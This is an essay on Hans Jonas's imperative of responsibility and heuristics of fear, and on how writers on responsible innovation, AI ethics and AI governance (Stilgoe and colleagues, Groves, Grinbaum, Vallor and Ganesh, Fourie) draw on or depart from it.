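# How AI ethics and responsible innovation use Hans Jonas

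## What Jonas argued about technology and the future

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-born Jewish philosopher who taught for many years at the New School for Social Research in New York. In his best-known book, *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984), he argued that modern technology gives people duties towards humans who do not yet exist. Writers on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), AI risk and responsible innovation (an approach to governing research and new technology while people are still developing them) cite different parts of that argument.

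Jonas came to ethics late, after work on ancient Gnosticism and the philosophy of biology. He was 76 when the book came out, and it sold more than 200,000 copies in Germany alone, according to Chacón Aguirre (2023) in *Rethinking Responsibility in a Planetary Age*. The environmental movement there made it a work of reference but read it selectively, as Theis (2019) remarks in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*. The book is easy to read selectively because its parts are easy to separate, so it helps to see first how Jonas connected them.

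### Why earlier ethics could stay close to home

Jonas (1972) starts his argument in *Technology and Responsibility* from the claim that earlier moral thought rested on four assumptions. The first was that dealings with the non-human world raised no moral questions, since ploughing and fishing seemed unable to do lasting harm to the earth or the sea. The second was that morality concerned what people did to one another, and the third was that human nature was fixed. The fourth was that the good or evil an act did lay close to it in time and place, so people could leave the long run to chance or providence.

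His evidence is mostly familiar maxims, such as loving one's neighbour or treating fellow humans as ends, which concern people alive at the same time as the agent. Acting well did not require scientific knowledge either. Kant thought ordinary intelligence was enough to tell people their duty. Aristotle also asked for experience and judgement, but by this he meant knowledge of the situation at hand. Nobody blamed an agent for the remote, unintended results of a careful, well-intentioned act.

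Jonas argued that modern technology upsets this because its effects are so large and because they accumulate. They spread across the planet and are often irreversible. His argument rests mainly on the accumulation. People who act later face a world that earlier actions have already altered, so the lessons of experience lose their value, and in the extreme case the accumulation destroys the conditions on which the whole series of actions depended. His leading example is damage to the biosphere. He also had in mind technologies that work on human beings: life extension, control of behaviour by drugs or electrodes in the brain, and genetic changes to later generations.

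For Jonas, people therefore have a duty to know the distant effects of what they do. But their power to predict lags behind their power to act, so they can never fully meet this duty, and Jonas concludes that ignorance of the final results is a reason for restraint. The duty also falls on a new kind of agent, society as a whole, because the sum of its actions is what matters. This puts the burden on public policy more than on private conduct. Yet "the non-existent has no lobby," as Jonas put it, and governments answer to present interests rather than to those of future people.

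Jonas's claim about all previous ethics is historically too sweeping. Theis notes that American writers had been developing nature-centred approaches, such as the "land ethic", since the late 1940s. But Jonas's argument depends only on the weaker claim that rules made for contemporaries give little guidance when harm builds up slowly and falls on people who cannot complain.

### The imperative, and why Kant's will not do

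Jonas's answer is the imperative of responsibility. Its positive form is that people should act so that the effects of their actions "are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". Its negative form is that those effects must not be "destructive of the future possibility of such life". In the 1972 essay, Jonas puts it more bluntly: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth."

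Jonas contrasted this with Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that one should act only on a principle one could will as a universal law. A principle fails Kant's test if universalizing it leads to a contradiction. A false promise fails because promising would collapse if everybody lied. Jonas objected that a policy of ruining the future can pass. The idea that humanity will one day end contains no contradiction, so neither does sacrificing the happiness or existence of later generations for the happiness of the living. Sacrificing the living for the unborn passes too. Since both policies are consistent, Kant's test gives no reason to prefer either, and the demand that the generations continue needs another basis.

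Kant also asks individuals to test a private choice by imagining that everyone made it, and real consequences play no part in the test. Jonas's rule concerns the actual effects of collective action over time. It doesn't require anyone to imagine a whole civilisation adopting a practice, because the civilisation has already adopted it.

The rule sets a lower limit on conduct and does not require anyone to make the future as large or as happy as possible. Jonas wrote that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness outweighed happiness throughout, which a utilitarian could hardly accept. The word "genuine" makes the limit stricter than bare survival, since actions that left our descendants alive but without whatever makes a life human would also violate the rule. The meaning of "genuine" is much less clear. Theis collects the related phrases in the book, such as the "true" human being and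 the "idea of man", and judges that a reader can make out their meaning only in outline.

### The heuristics of fear

A rule about the distant future is little use to people who cannot tell which actions endanger it. Jonas therefore proposed the heuristics of fear, a method of imagining a technology's worst long-range effects to find out what needs protection, and of giving bad forecasts priority over good ones. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, quotes the main passages at length, and they form a sequence of four steps.

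The first step is to imagine a technology's distant effects. Jonas wanted a "comparative futurology" that would use the best available science to project what a technology might do. The aim is as much to discover a value as to foresee an event. He thought people know what they do not want sooner than what they want, so a picture of human life deformed shows them what they had been taking for granted. The 1972 essay contains a good example, though Jonas does not present it there as an illustration of the method. Doctors use drugs or electrodes to relieve a patient's distress. Institutions then use the same means to relieve society of difficult people, and schools give children drugs to make them learn. Someone who recoils at drugging schoolchildren discovers that they care about children having their own motives for learning, which they would not have learned from a list of side effects. The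 forecast need not be accurate to do this. In a passage that Dinneen reproduces, Jonas says the scenarios serve as illustrations, not proofs, and that the principle they reveal can be certain even if the projection is not.

Next, Jonas argues, people have to let the imagined future affect them emotionally. People fear nuclear war without trying to, but few fear for strangers three centuries away. Jonas had conceded in 1972 that fear works for dangers near enough to hit ourselves but fails for remote ones. In the book, he therefore makes it a duty for people to educate themselves into a readiness to feel something at the mere thought of what may befall later generations. He distinguishes this fear, which takes deliberate effort, from the fear in Hobbes, which overcomes a person who faces a violent death.

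Jonas's rule for decisions is to give the prophecy of doom more heed than the prophecy of bliss when forecasts conflict. He gives two reasons, which work only together. The stakes are enormous, and we can't predict well enough to know which forecast is right. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review of the English edition in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes his defence of the alarmist. People issue such prophecies to prevent them from coming true, so it would be unjust to mock the prophet afterwards because things went well. That seems right when the warning prevented the harm. But the outcome can look much the same when the warning was baseless, so it is hard to test the rule by counting how often predicted disasters happen.

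Jonas holds that nobody may make the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole "a stake in the hazards of action". He calls this the axiom that validates the priority of the bad forecast, so the priority does not depend on thinking catastrophe likely. Suppose a project has a probability p of ending humanity, a loss L, and otherwise brings a gain G. Someone who maximises expected value goes ahead whenever (1 − p)G is greater than pL, and for any finite L there is some p small enough to allow it. Jonas's rule forbids the project however large G is, however small p is, and whether or not anyone can estimate p. But people can imagine a way for almost anything to cause extinction, so the rule needs some way to tell a real stake from a merely conceivable one.

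Jonas did allow some desperate gambles with other people's interests. In a passage from the German text that appears in the University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas (1903-1993)*, a sheet of extracts, he says that averting the greatest evil may in some circumstances justify staking everything others have, for their own sake, but that bringing about the greatest good never does. The great ventures of technology do not qualify, because people undertake them to improve on what they already have. The passage does not refute the argument that a dangerous technology is needed to escape a worse danger.

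*The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) points out that Jonas's imperative rests on his theory of being, although readers sometimes take fear to be the foundation of the whole theory. Jonas called fear a useful "first word" in the search for the good but denied that it was the last. He expected guarded progress to continue, and thought that fear, rightly understood, should give people the courage to take responsibility rather than paralyse them.

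### Responsibility for what is still to be done

Jonas (1981) wrote in *The concept of responsibility* that responsibility has moved to the centre of ethics for the first time because the effects of present actions reach so far. In law and everyday speech, responsibility mostly concerns what has already happened. A driver who has hit a cyclist, for example, must answer for it. Theis distinguishes this from the sense Jonas builds on, which concerns what a person has yet to do. This forward-looking responsibility comes from power. In another of the University of Vienna extracts, Jonas says that once the welfare of others has come into someone's keeping, control over it includes an obligation for it. A ship's captain is responsible for the passengers in this way before anything has gone wrong.

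Jonas took a parent's care for a newborn to be the archetype of all responsibility. The infant has made no agreement, but its helplessness obliges whoever is there to help. This responsibility is non-reciprocal, since the infant can give nothing in return. It extends to the child's whole existence and permits no time off, because the child's life goes on. It also concerns the adult the child will become, so it includes raising someone who can take on responsibility in turn.

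Jonas's other model of responsibility is the statesman. Parents have their duty by nature, whereas a politician seeks office, works through institutions and looks after people who are mostly strangers. Jonas nevertheless described both responsibilities as total, continuous and directed at the future. The comparison is weakest on the future. A child grows up and the parents let go, but a society has no natural adulthood, and Jonas himself insisted, against Marx, that no law of history lets a ruler predict where it is heading. He gave the statesman the modest rule of doing nothing that would prevent others like him from appearing later, so that responsible action stays possible. Theis finds this part of the book very general and in places trivial, and asks what it could mean to look after the "identity" of a highly complex society.

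Neither model fully covers people who are not yet born. An infant already exists, while the people of the twenty-fourth century do not, and Jonas accepts that what does not exist has no claim to exist. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021), a reconstruction of his argument, explains that for Jonas the duty is strictly owed to the "Idea of Man", not to future individuals. Humans are the only beings that we know of that can bear responsibility, so responsibility would vanish from the world if they died out. Jonas argues that having this capacity already obliges humans to ensure that it continues.

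For Jonas, the living must protect their descendants' ability to have duties at all, more than their happiness. If later people had lost their dignity and did not mind, their lack of protest would be "the gravest accusation", as the Claremont Review of Books quotes him. Even a perfect survey of future preferences would therefore not settle for him what the living must protect.

### The ground of the duty

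Jonas uses metaphysics, without appeal to religion, to explain why there should be responsible beings at all. He argues that all living things have purposes, even if their only purpose is to stay alive. (He traced this back to metabolism, a point that matters later for machines.) He says that being capable of purposes is good in itself, and that we know by intuition that it is infinitely better than purposelessness. In his view, beings that can respond to such a good, as humans can, have an obligation to it.

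Critics focus on Jonas's step from fact to duty, since philosophers from Hume onwards have doubted that an "ought" can follow from an "is". Jonas replied that the value-free picture of nature behind this doubt is itself metaphysical. That may be fair, but it shows only that his own picture is possible. He came close to admitting this in an endnote, which Dinneen and Theis both quote, where he says that his axiom exploits a spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible alternatives. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* adds that one person who felt no responsibility in front of a newborn would defeat the axiom's claim to be universally valid.

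Many readers have accepted the duty Jonas argued for without the metaphysics he based it on. The environmental movement did so, and law can too. Chacón Aguirre reports that responsibility for future generations entered Germany's constitution in 1994, and that in 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against a law in the name of a right to a future in keeping with human dignity. A judge can apply such provisions without holding any view about purposes in nature. But Jonas relied on metaphysics to make his ban unconditional, so a reader who gives up the metaphysics needs another reason to treat the ban as absolute.

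### Is Jonas a source of the precautionary principle?

Most policy that acts under uncertainty is not absolute in this way. The best-known example is the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of scientific certainty about a serious harm is not a reason to delay preventing it. Writers often trace the principle to Jonas. Dinneen reports general agreement that Jonas laid its theoretical foundation, but notes that he never mentions it himself. Chacón Aguirre names the book as a source of the term.

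Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, disputes the connection between Jonas's rule and the precautionary principle. He grants that both apply to public policy and urge care in advance. But Jonas never used the German legal term for the principle, *Vorsorgeprinzip*. He wrote of *Vorsicht*, which means ordinary caution.

The larger difference is how each rule treats uncertainty. A regulator who follows the precautionary principle might suspend a pesticide, weigh the cost of doing so, and revise the decision when better studies come in. Jonas, on Guillaume's reading, thought that uncertainty about the far effects of technology would never resolve, so the mere possibility of the worst outcome is enough to create an absolute obligation. Guillaume sides with Jonas because he thinks precaution tempered by economics is too weak for the scale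 of environmental damage. He also concedes that Jonas's version comes with a half-theological metaphysics and is hard to reconcile with democratic procedure.

Lawyers and officials may have taken encouragement from Jonas even though they wrote a milder rule, but that difference limits what a citation of him can support. A policy that permits a technology under monitoring, and tightens or loosens the terms as evidence arrives, applies the precautionary principle. Under Jonas's ban on staking humanity, evidence could show that a technology does not threaten humanity as a whole, but no evidence about its benefits could make such a threat acceptable.

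## Responsibility for the future in responsible innovation frameworks

Writers on responsible innovation have drawn more on Jonas's idea of forward-looking responsibility than on his ban on gambling with humanity. *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013) sets out the field's best-known framework, designed for the UK's public research funders and the scientists they fund.

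They cite Jonas twice, both times in a parenthesis with several other authors. The first time, he appears as one of the writers who broadened debates about responsibility in the later twentieth century, and the second time in support of a turn from liability towards care and responsiveness. They do not mention him in their account of the four dimensions, the part of the article that others use most. The second citation matters more to their argument, because the framework depends on there being a kind of responsibility other than liability, but the other authors cited with Jonas support that point equally well.

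### From liability to four dimensions

Liability means finding who is to blame for a harm after it has happened. This is difficult with new technologies because many people contribute to them, the harm may appear decades later, and each contributor can claim that nobody could have known. Testing a product before its release helps only with the harms somebody thinks to test for. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem in 1980. The effects of a technology are hard to foresee while it is new and easy to change, and by the time they are obvious, it is hard to change.

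Stilgoe and colleagues conclude that responsibility has to start earlier. Care means looking after what needs it before anything goes wrong, and responsiveness means changing course as people learn more. They use these two ideas to define responsible innovation as "taking care of the future", which people do by jointly looking after today's science and innovation.

The definition leads to four dimensions:

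- Anticipation means asking "what if?" about a technology's possible effects, including unlikely ones.
- Reflexivity means that scientists and funders examine their own assumptions and commitments, and accept that others may see the issue differently.
- Inclusion means bringing the public and other outsiders into the discussion early.
- Responsiveness means being able to change the direction of the work, or stop it, because of what the other three turn up.

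The same three authors and three American colleagues published a slightly different version that year in a book chapter, *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* (Owen and colleagues, 2013). Its definition includes a collective commitment of care for the future, and the chapter replaces inclusion with deliberation. This change matters a little, since a funder can include people in a meeting without deliberating with them. But both versions include care in the definition and then describe how to organise research.

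The dimensions themselves come from questions that members of the British public kept raising in organised discussions of new technologies, such as who would benefit, who would be in control and why anyone wanted to do this at all. So Jonas influenced at most the word "care" in the definition. Neither the definition nor the dimensions specify what about the future most needs care, which was Jonas's main question.

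### The SPICE balloon test

The article's worked example is SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a British project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Large volcanic eruptions cool the earth by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, and the researchers wanted to know whether people could do the same. Part of their plan was to test a delivery system by tethering a balloon about a kilometre up and pumping water to it through a hose.

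The funder made the test conditional on a review by an independent panel, which applied five criteria. The first two, which were conventional, required the team to show that it had identified the risks of the test and could manage them, and that it was complying with the relevant regulations. The other three required it to communicate the nature and purpose of the project clearly, describe the possible applications and impacts and how they would be reviewed, and find out what the public and interested groups thought. In June 2011 the panel passed the team on the first two criteria and asked it to do more work on the other three. The funder postponed the test that September, and the team cancelled it in May 2012.

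An ordinary safety review would have approved the balloon launch, since a hose spraying water over an airfield endangers almost nobody. The panel held it back because of the criteria about the future the experiment might lead to and the people who would live with the results. Forward-looking responsibility therefore had a real effect, since without it the panel would have had no reason to consider consequences beyond the airfield.

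However, the criteria did not determine whether anyone should develop the technology. A team could satisfy all five and then either build a full-scale system or give up. The criteria did not directly cause the cancellation either. The project's leader gave two main reasons for it: there were no agreed rules for outdoor geoengineering experiments, and people connected with the project had applied for a patent on similar technology, which raised a conflict of interest. The review may have made the team more alert to such problems, but the panel had not known about the patent application. The case is also weak evidence that the framework works in general, because Stilgoe and colleagues developed it partly through their work on SPICE.

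Jonas's own rule may not have given a clearer answer. The balloon did not put humanity at stake, though spreading particles around the whole planet might. A supporter could reply that geoengineering is the kind of desperate measure against a greater evil that Jonas was willing to allow. Judging that reply would require knowing how bad climate change will get and whether cutting emissions could still prevent the worst of it, neither of which can be worked out from Jonas's rule.

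### Care for the future without the metaphysics

Other writers in the field use much more of Jonas. The social theorist Barbara Adam and the philosopher Christopher Groves argue that technological societies suffer from structural irresponsibility, because their actions have effects further into the future than they can foresee. In *Futures Tended* (2011), they propose an ethics of care as an alternative. It draws on the phenomenological idea that human life is always directed towards a future, and on feminist work about how people learn responsibility by looking after one another.

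Groves gives the argument in detail in an earlier article in *Future ethics*. He compares two ways of harming someone who is not yet born. In the first, a person leaves broken glass in the undergrowth and a child later steps on it. The wrong is the same whenever the child was born, so it seems natural to say that future people have rights. In the second, a company sells a pesticide that has passed the best tests available. Thirty years later, people discover that residues have been building up in animals and humans far from the farms, and that birth defects have increased.

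Unlike the person with the glass, who ignored something everybody knows, the company ignored nothing. Its chemical did harm through a mechanism that nobody had described, perhaps in combination with other chemicals. A right not to be harmed gives little guidance here, because nobody could have said at the time of the sale which act would violate it. Groves thinks such ignorance is inherent in novel technologies, since a new substance has no track record.

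Groves quotes Jonas, who asks what will happen to a being if I do not take care of it, and comments that "the more obscure the answer, the more clearly delineated is the responsibility." Not knowing is usually an excuse in law, but for a parent or a nurse it is a reason to pay closer attention. Groves argues that responsibility towards the future should be like that of the parent or nurse, and that it should be non-reciprocal, as it was for Jonas.

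People care about particular persons and things, while the distant future is impersonal. Groves responds to this difficulty by arguing that care spreads from particular attachments to wider concerns. Someone who loves a sick relative may start to campaign for public healthcare and end up joining a political party. People also care about landscapes, works of art and institutions that will outlast them. A scientist who became convinced that scientific knowledge would soon vanish would feel that this diminished their current work.

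Groves derives two principles from this. The first is that people should preserve and enhance the potential of what they find valuable, including the relationships that sustain it. The second is that they should preserve the capacity of future generations to care. For this he adopts Jonas's ban on gambling with the existence or essence of humanity, which he calls the "ultimate principle of care". His argument is structured much like that of Jonas, who wanted to protect our descendants' ability to bear responsibility, but it starts from attachments people already have and does not depend on nature having purposes.

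This makes the duty easier to accept. I think it also inevitably makes the duty weaker, because attachments vary.

Someone who cares about a quarry town's jobs and someone who cares about the landscape will want opposite things, because each wants to preserve what they value. The argument also gives no duty to a person with few attachments beyond their own lifetime. Groves shows how concern for the future can grow out of ordinary life, but an absolute ban must also bind people who lack that concern.

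Groves's later article, *Logic of Choice or Logic of Care?* (2015), applies care to regulation. He compares the usual picture of regulation to the governor on a steam engine, which reduces the pressure when it gets too high. This works because engineers have already established what pressure is safe, but nobody has established safe limits for a new technology. Studies of the pesticide DDT's risks to human health, for example, could miss the way it built up in birds. Precaution does not fully solve the problem, since some people will want to be precautionary about the environment and others about the economy. Groves therefore wants the public to take part in shaping innovation from within, and institutions to acquire something like virtues. This takes him back towards the 2013 framework, with a fuller account of the reasons for adopting it.

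### Innovators as parents

The physicist and philosopher Alexei Grinbaum, with Groves, developed another of Jonas's ideas in a 2013 chapter, *What Is "Responsible" about Responsible Innovation?*, which compares innovators to parents. In Grinbaum's version of the comparison in *The old-new meaning of the researcher's responsibility* (2015), parents owe it to other people, including those not yet born, not to raise children who ignore their responsibilities. Technologies also have effects their makers did not plan, so he argues that innovators should "teach" them well by turning moral values into technical specifications.

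The analogy is attractive because it makes a vague duty manageable. An engineer can do something about the device they are building, whereas nobody knows how to care for everyone who will ever live. Grinbaum adds the stories of Rabbi Loew of Prague and Victor Frankenstein. Loew made a golem, an artificial man, to protect the city's Jews. When it went berserk, the community told him to deal with it, and he reversed the procedure that had made it. Frankenstein could not unmake his monster, and he kept his moral doubts to himself while it killed people. Modern technology is often closer to the monster, because it changes the world in ways that are hard to reverse.

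Jonas bases parental duty on the newborn's helplessness. In Grinbaum's analogy, however, the child is the technology, and the people who need protection are third parties it might hurt. A new pesticide is not helpless and has no claim on its maker. The analogy therefore keeps the long-term, forward-looking character of parental duty without Jonas's reason for it.

The analogy with parenthood is also a poor guide to when innovators should stop. Parents should not give up on a child who is turning out badly, but innovators sometimes ought to abandon a project, as the SPICE team abandoned its balloon test. Grinbaum's story of the golem fits such cases better, because Rabbi Loew acted responsibly by unmaking what he had made.

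A third difficulty is that a technology may have thousands of makers, while a child has two parents. Grinbaum deals with this by adding the philosopher Hannah Arendt's notion of collective responsibility, which is political and distinct from guilt. People bear it for things they have not done, because they belong to a group they cannot voluntarily leave. He holds that specialists in quantum theory share this responsibility for a world with nuclear weapons, whatever their own involvement. But the condition that members cannot voluntarily leave seems a bad fit, because a physicist can resign. Grinbaum could answer that the public will still see anyone who resigns as a physicist, but this does more to explain why people assign the responsibility than to show that they are right to.

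A debate at AFINO, a Norwegian network on responsible innovation, further tested the parental picture of responsibility. In AFINO's *Responsibility as care*, Erik Thorstensen and Tim Dassler argued that care should be the foundation of the field and that the four dimensions only express it. They did not mention Jonas, which suggests that the vocabulary of care is now widely used independently of him. They proposed replacing the question "who are the stakeholders?" with "who should we care for?" In research on salmon farming, the term "stakeholders" can include even sea lice.

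Their colleague Giovanni De Grandis objected that care tends to be paternalistic, and he proposed constructive mistrust and responsible ownership as foundations. Dassler and Thorstensen replied in *Responsibility without care?* with a thought experiment in which research is the researcher's child. They argued that an infant does not need a parent's distrust, that an adolescent may benefit from some, and that any such distrust comes from care. They also argued that mature care respects the other party, and that competition and funding often prevent researchers from acting on the care they already feel.

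The reply is persuasive about motivation, since mistrust alone gives nobody a reason to be responsible. It answers the worry about paternalism less well. The people a technology affects are not the researcher's children, and De Grandis's mistrust is useful because a researcher who loves a project may be the last person to see what is wrong with it.

### Who decides what to protect

Jonas and the 2013 framework differ most over ends. Jonas fixed one in advance, the continuation of genuine human life, and no vote or consultation could change it. Stilgoe and colleagues leave the ends of innovation open and ask researchers, funders and the public to work them out together, because they think experts and officials have too often settled the purposes of research before anyone else could speak.

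Jonas also doubted that democracies could meet this responsibility, because voters are reluctant to give up comforts for strangers. Late in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he compared communist states with liberal ones and granted that an autocracy can more easily impose unpopular sacrifices. He even considered whether rulers might one day need a version of Plato's noble lie, a falsehood told for the public's good. Critics, including the historian of ideas Richard Wolin, have therefore accused him of sympathy for authoritarian rule.

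Dinneen defends Jonas against this by distinguishing the fear Jonas had in mind from Hobbes's. Rulers do not spread Jonas's kind of fear through falsehoods or use it to make their subjects submit, and citizens of a democracy can cultivate it as well as anyone. It also counts in Jonas's favour that he was comparing systems rather than recommending one, and that he found communism too attached to the dream of technological abundance to be a safe guardian of the future.

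The defence of Jonas works for his heuristics of fear but less well for his politics, because the problem of consent remains whatever kind of fear people feel. If the end is fixed and a majority votes against it, either the end or the majority has to give way, and Jonas never explained convincingly how a democracy should handle that. Constitutions offer a partial answer, since they protect some ends from ordinary majorities while leaving the means to politics. The 2013 framework has the reverse problem, because a well-run deliberation among living people could conclude that a grave risk to later generations is worth taking, and nothing in the framework's four dimensions would make that conclusion irresponsible.

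### Other foundations

René von Schomberg, a philosopher who worked on science policy at the European Commission, wrote the most quoted definition of responsible research and innovation (RRI), the European Union's version of responsible innovation. He called it "a transparent, interactive process by which societal actors and innovators become mutually responsive" with a view to whether an innovation is ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. He based the meaning of these terms on the EU treaties, which commit the Union to aims such as sustainable development, fundamental rights and a competitive economy. He declined to rely on an idea of the good life because, as AFINO reports, people have many different ideas of it and the state should not choose among them.

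This way of choosing aims is more democratic than Jonas's, since elected governments signed the treaties. But the aims can conflict, and the treaties do not establish whether a competitive economy or sustainability takes priority in a particular case. Governments can also amend the treaties. On this approach, the interests of people in the twenty-fourth century count because Europe has agreed that they do. That justification is adequate for a funding programme, but it would not have satisfied Jonas.

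Daniele Ruggiu proposes basing RRI on human rights. As Groves describes the proposal, regulators would apply firm rules to finished products and use broader principles, ultimately human rights, to guide innovation still under way. Groves objects that products can carry open-ended uncertainties too. In *Inescapable Frameworks*, Ruggiu (2019) notes that the field still has no shared definition. He treats care and rights as distinct moral frameworks that people appeal to even when they seem to agree about RRI.

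Discourse ethics offers a foundation for the deliberation itself. In Jürgen Habermas's version, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a free and reasoned discussion. This explains why inclusion is a moral requirement and not just a way to win public acceptance. An evident problem is that people who do not exist yet are affected but cannot take part. Participants can speak for them, but the outcome then depends on how well they do so.

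Karl-Otto Apel, who developed discourse ethics alongside Habermas, came closer to Jonas's concern. He held that anyone who argues seriously has already accepted certain norms, such as treating others as equal partners in the discussion, and that this commits them to the survival of the human community in which argument takes place. If that is right, there is a duty to keep humanity going that doesn't depend on a metaphysics of nature. The last step is the weak point, because arguing with people plausibly commits us to respecting them, but it is less clear that it commits us to ensuring that people still exist in a thousand years.

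In *Varieties of responsibility* (2018), Ibo van de Poel and Martin Sand ask what it means to call an innovator responsible, leaving aside the question of ultimate ends. They identify two problems. The first is that it is hard to allocate responsibility for particular effects, because innovation involves many people and long, unpredictable causal chains. The second is a trade-off between kinds of responsibility, because blaming people for the past can undermine their care for the future. If a company punishes engineers for every defect, for example, they have a reason not to look for defects.

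Van de Poel and Sand's solution is to distinguish the kinds of responsibility more carefully. Innovators can be responsible for how they conduct the process as well as for its results, and they can owe an account of their decisions without being to blame for the outcome. For example, an engineer who reports a fault early can explain how it arose without being punished for it. Van de Poel and Sand also treat responsibility as a virtue, a settled readiness to take on responsibilities, which may go beyond what others could demand.

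This eases the trade-off more than it eases the problem of allocating responsibility. Identifiable people can be held accountable for a process even when they cannot be held accountable for its distant effects, but an innovator remains free to decline a virtue that goes beyond duty. Jonas did not allow that freedom, because he derived the obligation from power itself.

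## Duties of care and the living organism in AI ethics and machine ethics

Jonas claims that power over others creates an obligation to them. This claim applies readily to AI, because companies and public bodies use AI systems on people who never agreed to it and often cannot avoid it. Much of the philosophical debate about responsibility for AI, however, is about whom to blame when a system does harm.

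Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. Its engineers did not program the specific movement, its owner was not steering, and the car cannot be held responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes it as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories let us assign and how much we strongly intuit that somebody should bear. Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous machines create such gaps, while *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that they do not necessarily create them.

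### From blame to social care

Shannon Vallor and Bhargavi Ganesh (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the imperative of responsibility*, agree that today's AI tools lack the kind of agency that can bear responsibility. But they see responsibility as "a relational practice of social care in the exercise of power", not as a fact to be discovered about agents or a set of criteria that agents have to meet. This practice responds to other people's vulnerability to that power. On this view, a responsibility gap is a reason to create responsible agents where there are none yet.

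One of their historical examples is steamboat engineering. Boilers on American steamboats often exploded in the early nineteenth century, and an explosion could destroy the evidence of who was at fault. In 1838 Congress passed a law that set up weak inspections and treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but the accidents continued. A second law, in 1852, limited boiler pressure and required proper tests and licences for engineers and pilots. It gave particular people the job of keeping passengers safe, whether or not anyone had yet done anything wrong, whereas the first law had relied heavily on blame.

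The search for responsible parties can still be useful, and Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, show how to do it carefully. They distinguish four senses of "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O": causing an event, having duties that come with a role, being liable to legal sanction, and being morally responsible. They apply the scheme to a fictitious collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one, where it lets an investigator separate the company whose software contributed to the collision from the people whose job was to prevent it. Vallor and Ganesh start from responsibility *to* others, which Porter, Ryan and colleagues do not include as a separate element but regard as implicit in such things as a legal duty of care.

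The difference would matter to someone wrongly refused a loan by an automated system. If the lender followed every rule, an inquiry into fault may find nobody to blame and end there. A lender with a duty of care would still have to hear the complaint, correct the decision and change the system to prevent the same error. Ganesh argues in *Policy Approaches for Building a Responsible Ecosystem* that current practice does not reliably work this way. "Responsible AI" has come to mean mostly the design changes that some companies made after a handful of successful activist campaigns, and there is no consistent way for affected people's concerns to improve systems at scale.

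Social care cannot fully replace blame. The family of a dead pedestrian may want someone to answer for the death, and a company could talk about its caring practices to avoid paying compensation. It seems better to treat care as an additional duty, like Jonas's forward-looking responsibility.

Vallor and Ganesh's title repeats that of Jonas's book, and their argument starts from the same point as his example of the ship's captain, who owes the passengers care because they are in his power. But borrowers and steamboat passengers are alive and can complain, unlike infants or the people of the twenty-fourth century, so care for them can be a two-way practice in which they help to correct the institutions that have power over them. This care doesn't need Jonas's metaphysics or his ban on gambling with humanity. *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, reaches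 a similar position by building on the care ethics of the political theorist Joan Tronto. Its first principle is attentiveness to what different people need.

### Jonas in AI governance and AI ethics

A duty of care can apply even where nobody intended harm. Leslie (2020), in *Tackling COVID-19 through responsible AI innovation*, describes a commercial tool for predicting health risks in the United States. Its designers used the cost of patients' healthcare to measure how ill they were. Black patients tended to have lower costs than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care and less trust in medical services, so they were often far sicker than white patients with the same score. Leslie feared that such biases would do more damage in the pandemic, which was already harming disadvantaged groups most. A designer who felt responsible for everyone exposed to the tool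 would have had a reason to ask which patients the measure might misjudge.

This is close to Jonas's idea of responsibility, but Leslie opens with another predecessor, the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1955 von Neumann warned that the effects of technology were outpacing people's ethical and political ability to manage them. He also thought the ingenuity behind the danger could benefit humanity, which suits Leslie's purpose because he wants researchers to use AI against the virus and to do so responsibly. Jonas's preference for the worse forecast would have been an awkward start to that argument. Leslie draws the practical guidance from applied ethics, responsible innovation and the social study of science.

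Fourie (2025), in *Beyond Risk*, uses Jonas to explain why discussions of responsible AI concentrate on risk. For example, the European Commission listed six problems when it prepared the EU's AI Act, and by Fourie's count only one concerned the danger of failing to benefit from AI. Fourie presents Jonas's heuristics of fear as evidence that emphasizing responsibility "almost naturally" turns into emphasizing risk mitigation.

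This fairly describes one side of Jonas, although it does not show that he influenced AI regulation. It leaves out Jonas's account of the parent, whose duty includes raising a child who can eventually act independently. That duty is quite similar to what Fourie wants to add to AI policy, which he calls freedom, meaning people's capabilities and the opportunities open to them.

In Fourie's framework, outside experts, developers and affected people judge an AI system's effects in 14 areas, such as health, education and safety. For each area, they multiply the significance of the effect (scored from −2 to +2) by the number of people affected (scored from 1 to 5) and the likelihood (scored from 1 to 5). A severe but unlikely harm to more than ten million people scores −2 × 5 × 1 = −10. A moderate and almost certain benefit to as many people in another area scores 1 × 5 × 5 = 25, for a total of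 +15. Jonas would not allow this addition if the harm put humanity as a whole at stake. Fourie intends the scores to support discussion alongside separate risk assessments, so a positive total does not oblige policymakers to accept the harm. But the calculation gives the worst case no extra weight, even though Fourie cites Jonas for the practice of anticipating it.

Other citations of Jonas support very little. Latif, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *AGI*, discuss what artificial general intelligence (AI with human-like abilities across many domains) could do for education. Under the heading "What is Ethics?", they quote Jonas's imperative from a 2023 work by Krzysztof Janowicz. They then turn to eight principles for machine learning, such as evaluating bias, making operations reproducible and protecting privacy. The quotation supports none of these principles, because none depends on the permanence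 of genuine human life. Jonas did have something to offer on education. His example of drugging schoolchildren raises a question about motives for learning that one could also ask about an AI tutor that does too much of the thinking.

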